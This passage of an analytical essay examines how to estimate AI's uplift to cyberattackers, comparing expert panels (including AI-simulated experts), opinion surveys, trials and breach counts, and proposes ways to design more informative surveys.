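| Disagreement | Disappears into a percentage | Experts discuss it and can revise |
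| Participants | Hundreds or thousands | About ten |

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 100%. Some also seem to have lost track of the task. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Nobody would have noticed those answers in a survey.

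For eight other types of attack, Murray and colleagues had no human panel and used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. On the ransomware attack, which had both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts came close to the humans on probabilities but gave values up to 70% lower for some quantities. Such differences compound when a risk model multiplies its factors, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but they probably share most of their errors because one model played all five.

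The simulations also produced a result that looks like a discovery and may be partly an artefact. In two scenarios, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower than the ranges in the baseline. To see why that matters, take the formula they use for the average of an uncertain quantity:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

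Suppose the best guess for damage per attack without AI is $1 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $19.5 million. The average is $4 million. With AI, a simulated expert raises the best guess to $1.5 million but lowers the highest value to $5.5 million. The average falls to $2 million, even though the estimate for a typical attack has risen.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they're right. Their panels still have a big advantage over a survey, because critics can find the number they disagree with and argue about it. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), defends using expert judgement because historical data are scarce, and aims to cover all the systemic risks in the EU code. But experts who reason carefully can still be wrong as a group, as the forecasts of the laboratory trial showed, so an assessor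 should prefer a trial or a count where one exists.

### What surveys are good for

A survey can help estimate uplift when it collects facts that respondents know. Defenders' readiness is the best example. Suppose trials showed that AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 10% against businesses without two-factor authentication, and makes no difference against the rest. The average effect would depend on the share of businesses without it, which a survey can estimate. In DSIT's survey, 47% of businesses required it, so the average gain would be 53% of 5 percentage points, or about 2.7 points.

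Surveys can also help assessors choose what to investigate. For example, the wide gap between Bitdefender's and SANS's figures for malware is a good reason to examine some malware samples. Assessors could ask organisations that report a confirmed attack to share their records as evidence. To set broader priorities, researchers can use more structured methods, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts.

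Surveys are more doubtful as early warning, because the existing ones gave little advance sign of the rise in attacks in late 2026. A sudden change in the answers to an identical question could still justify calling insurers or incident responders. A false alarm would take up an afternoon of their time, but it would do much more harm if it triggered new regulation or stopped the release of a model.

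A survey result shouldn't serve as a threshold for action. If a government promised to act once 80% of organisations reported AI-enabled attacks, a few weeks of alarming news coverage could push the figure past 80% without any change in attacks. The figure might also stay below 80% while a small number of attackers did far more damage. People also shouldn't use a survey to estimate how much AI helps attackers.

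### The risk of waiting too long

The obvious objection is that good trials take time, and attackers won't wait for the results. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) also reports their call for urgent action. The marked rise the British agency, the NCSC, later described began about three months after the warning. In December, its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argued that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

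In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. One of their examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. Those nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 1 in 20 chance of failing, nine in a row would succeed 63% of the time.

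On the other side, they quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI, which would mean measuring uplift first. Bengio and colleagues call this conflict the "evidence dilemma". Governments risk entrenching measures that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

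Casper and colleagues are right that uncertainty is not a reason to do nothing, but acting on weak evidence does not require treating it as strong. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if uplift is large, and none if it is small. If the probability of large uplift is 30%, the expected benefit is $30 million, so the safeguard is worth buying even without a survey. A survey that raised the probability to 34% would raise the expected benefit to $34 million, which would affect the decision only if the safeguard cost between $30 million and $34 million.

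Assessors can also get evidence other than surveys without waiting two years for a trial. They can test a new model's capabilities within weeks of its release, and regulators can count breach reports almost as quickly, as Japan's did in October 2026. Casper and colleagues think AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks. Requiring companies to report incidents in enough detail would serve that aim better than another opinion survey.

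### How to design a more informative survey

A survey could earn more weight if its results would look different in a world with large uplift and a world with small uplift. Five changes would help:

- Ask about one specific incident, such as the organisation's most recent attack, including when it happened and whether it succeeded.
- Ask what evidence showed that the attacker used AI. A prompt found inside the malware should count separately from an analyst's impression of the writing style.
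- Draw a probability sample of organisations, and ask for the person who handled the incident.
- Publish the full wording of every question, the response rate and all the results.
- Repeat the same questions at regular intervals.

A survey can estimate the share of attacks that involve AI by asking about a specific incident, but not by asking about the whole year. The researchers would also need to know how many attacks each organisation faced. Suppose one company has 900 attacks a year, 10% of them with AI, and another has 100, 50% of them with AI. If each company's most recent attack counts equally, the expected estimate is 30%, while the true share is 14%.

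If surveys broke down reports of AI use by the evidence behind them, readers could see how much of a headline figure depends on guesswork. For example, 40% of organisations might blame AI for their latest attack while only 3% had recovered a prompt or had confirmation from an AI developer. The 3% would underestimate AI use, but a rise to 9% with investigators' methods unchanged would be much better evidence of a real increase than a rise in the 40%.

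Repeated surveys need samples large enough to detect a change. With 1,000 randomly chosen organisations in each of two years and a true share of around 20%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3.5 percentage points. A rise from 20% to 22% would therefore mean little, but a rise to 26% would be worth taking seriously. Surveying the same organisations each year would usually reduce this random variation.

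Even this survey couldn't show what the attackers would have done without AI. Suppose it found that attacks with direct evidence of AI succeeded twice as often as other attacks on similar companies. That result might have a 60% chance of appearing if uplift is large. It might still have a 20% chance if uplift is small, because the most skilled gangs may have been the first to adopt AI. The ratio of these chances is 3, which would raise a 30% belief in large uplift to 56%. That is well short of the trial's 77%, but a much larger increase than the one to 34%.

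The cheapest way to start is probably to extend the UK government's breaches survey, which runs every year with a random sample and a published method. Its interviewers already ask affected businesses about their most disruptive breach. If they also asked what evidence, if any, showed that the attacker had used AI, they would get answers from roughly 900 businesses a year.
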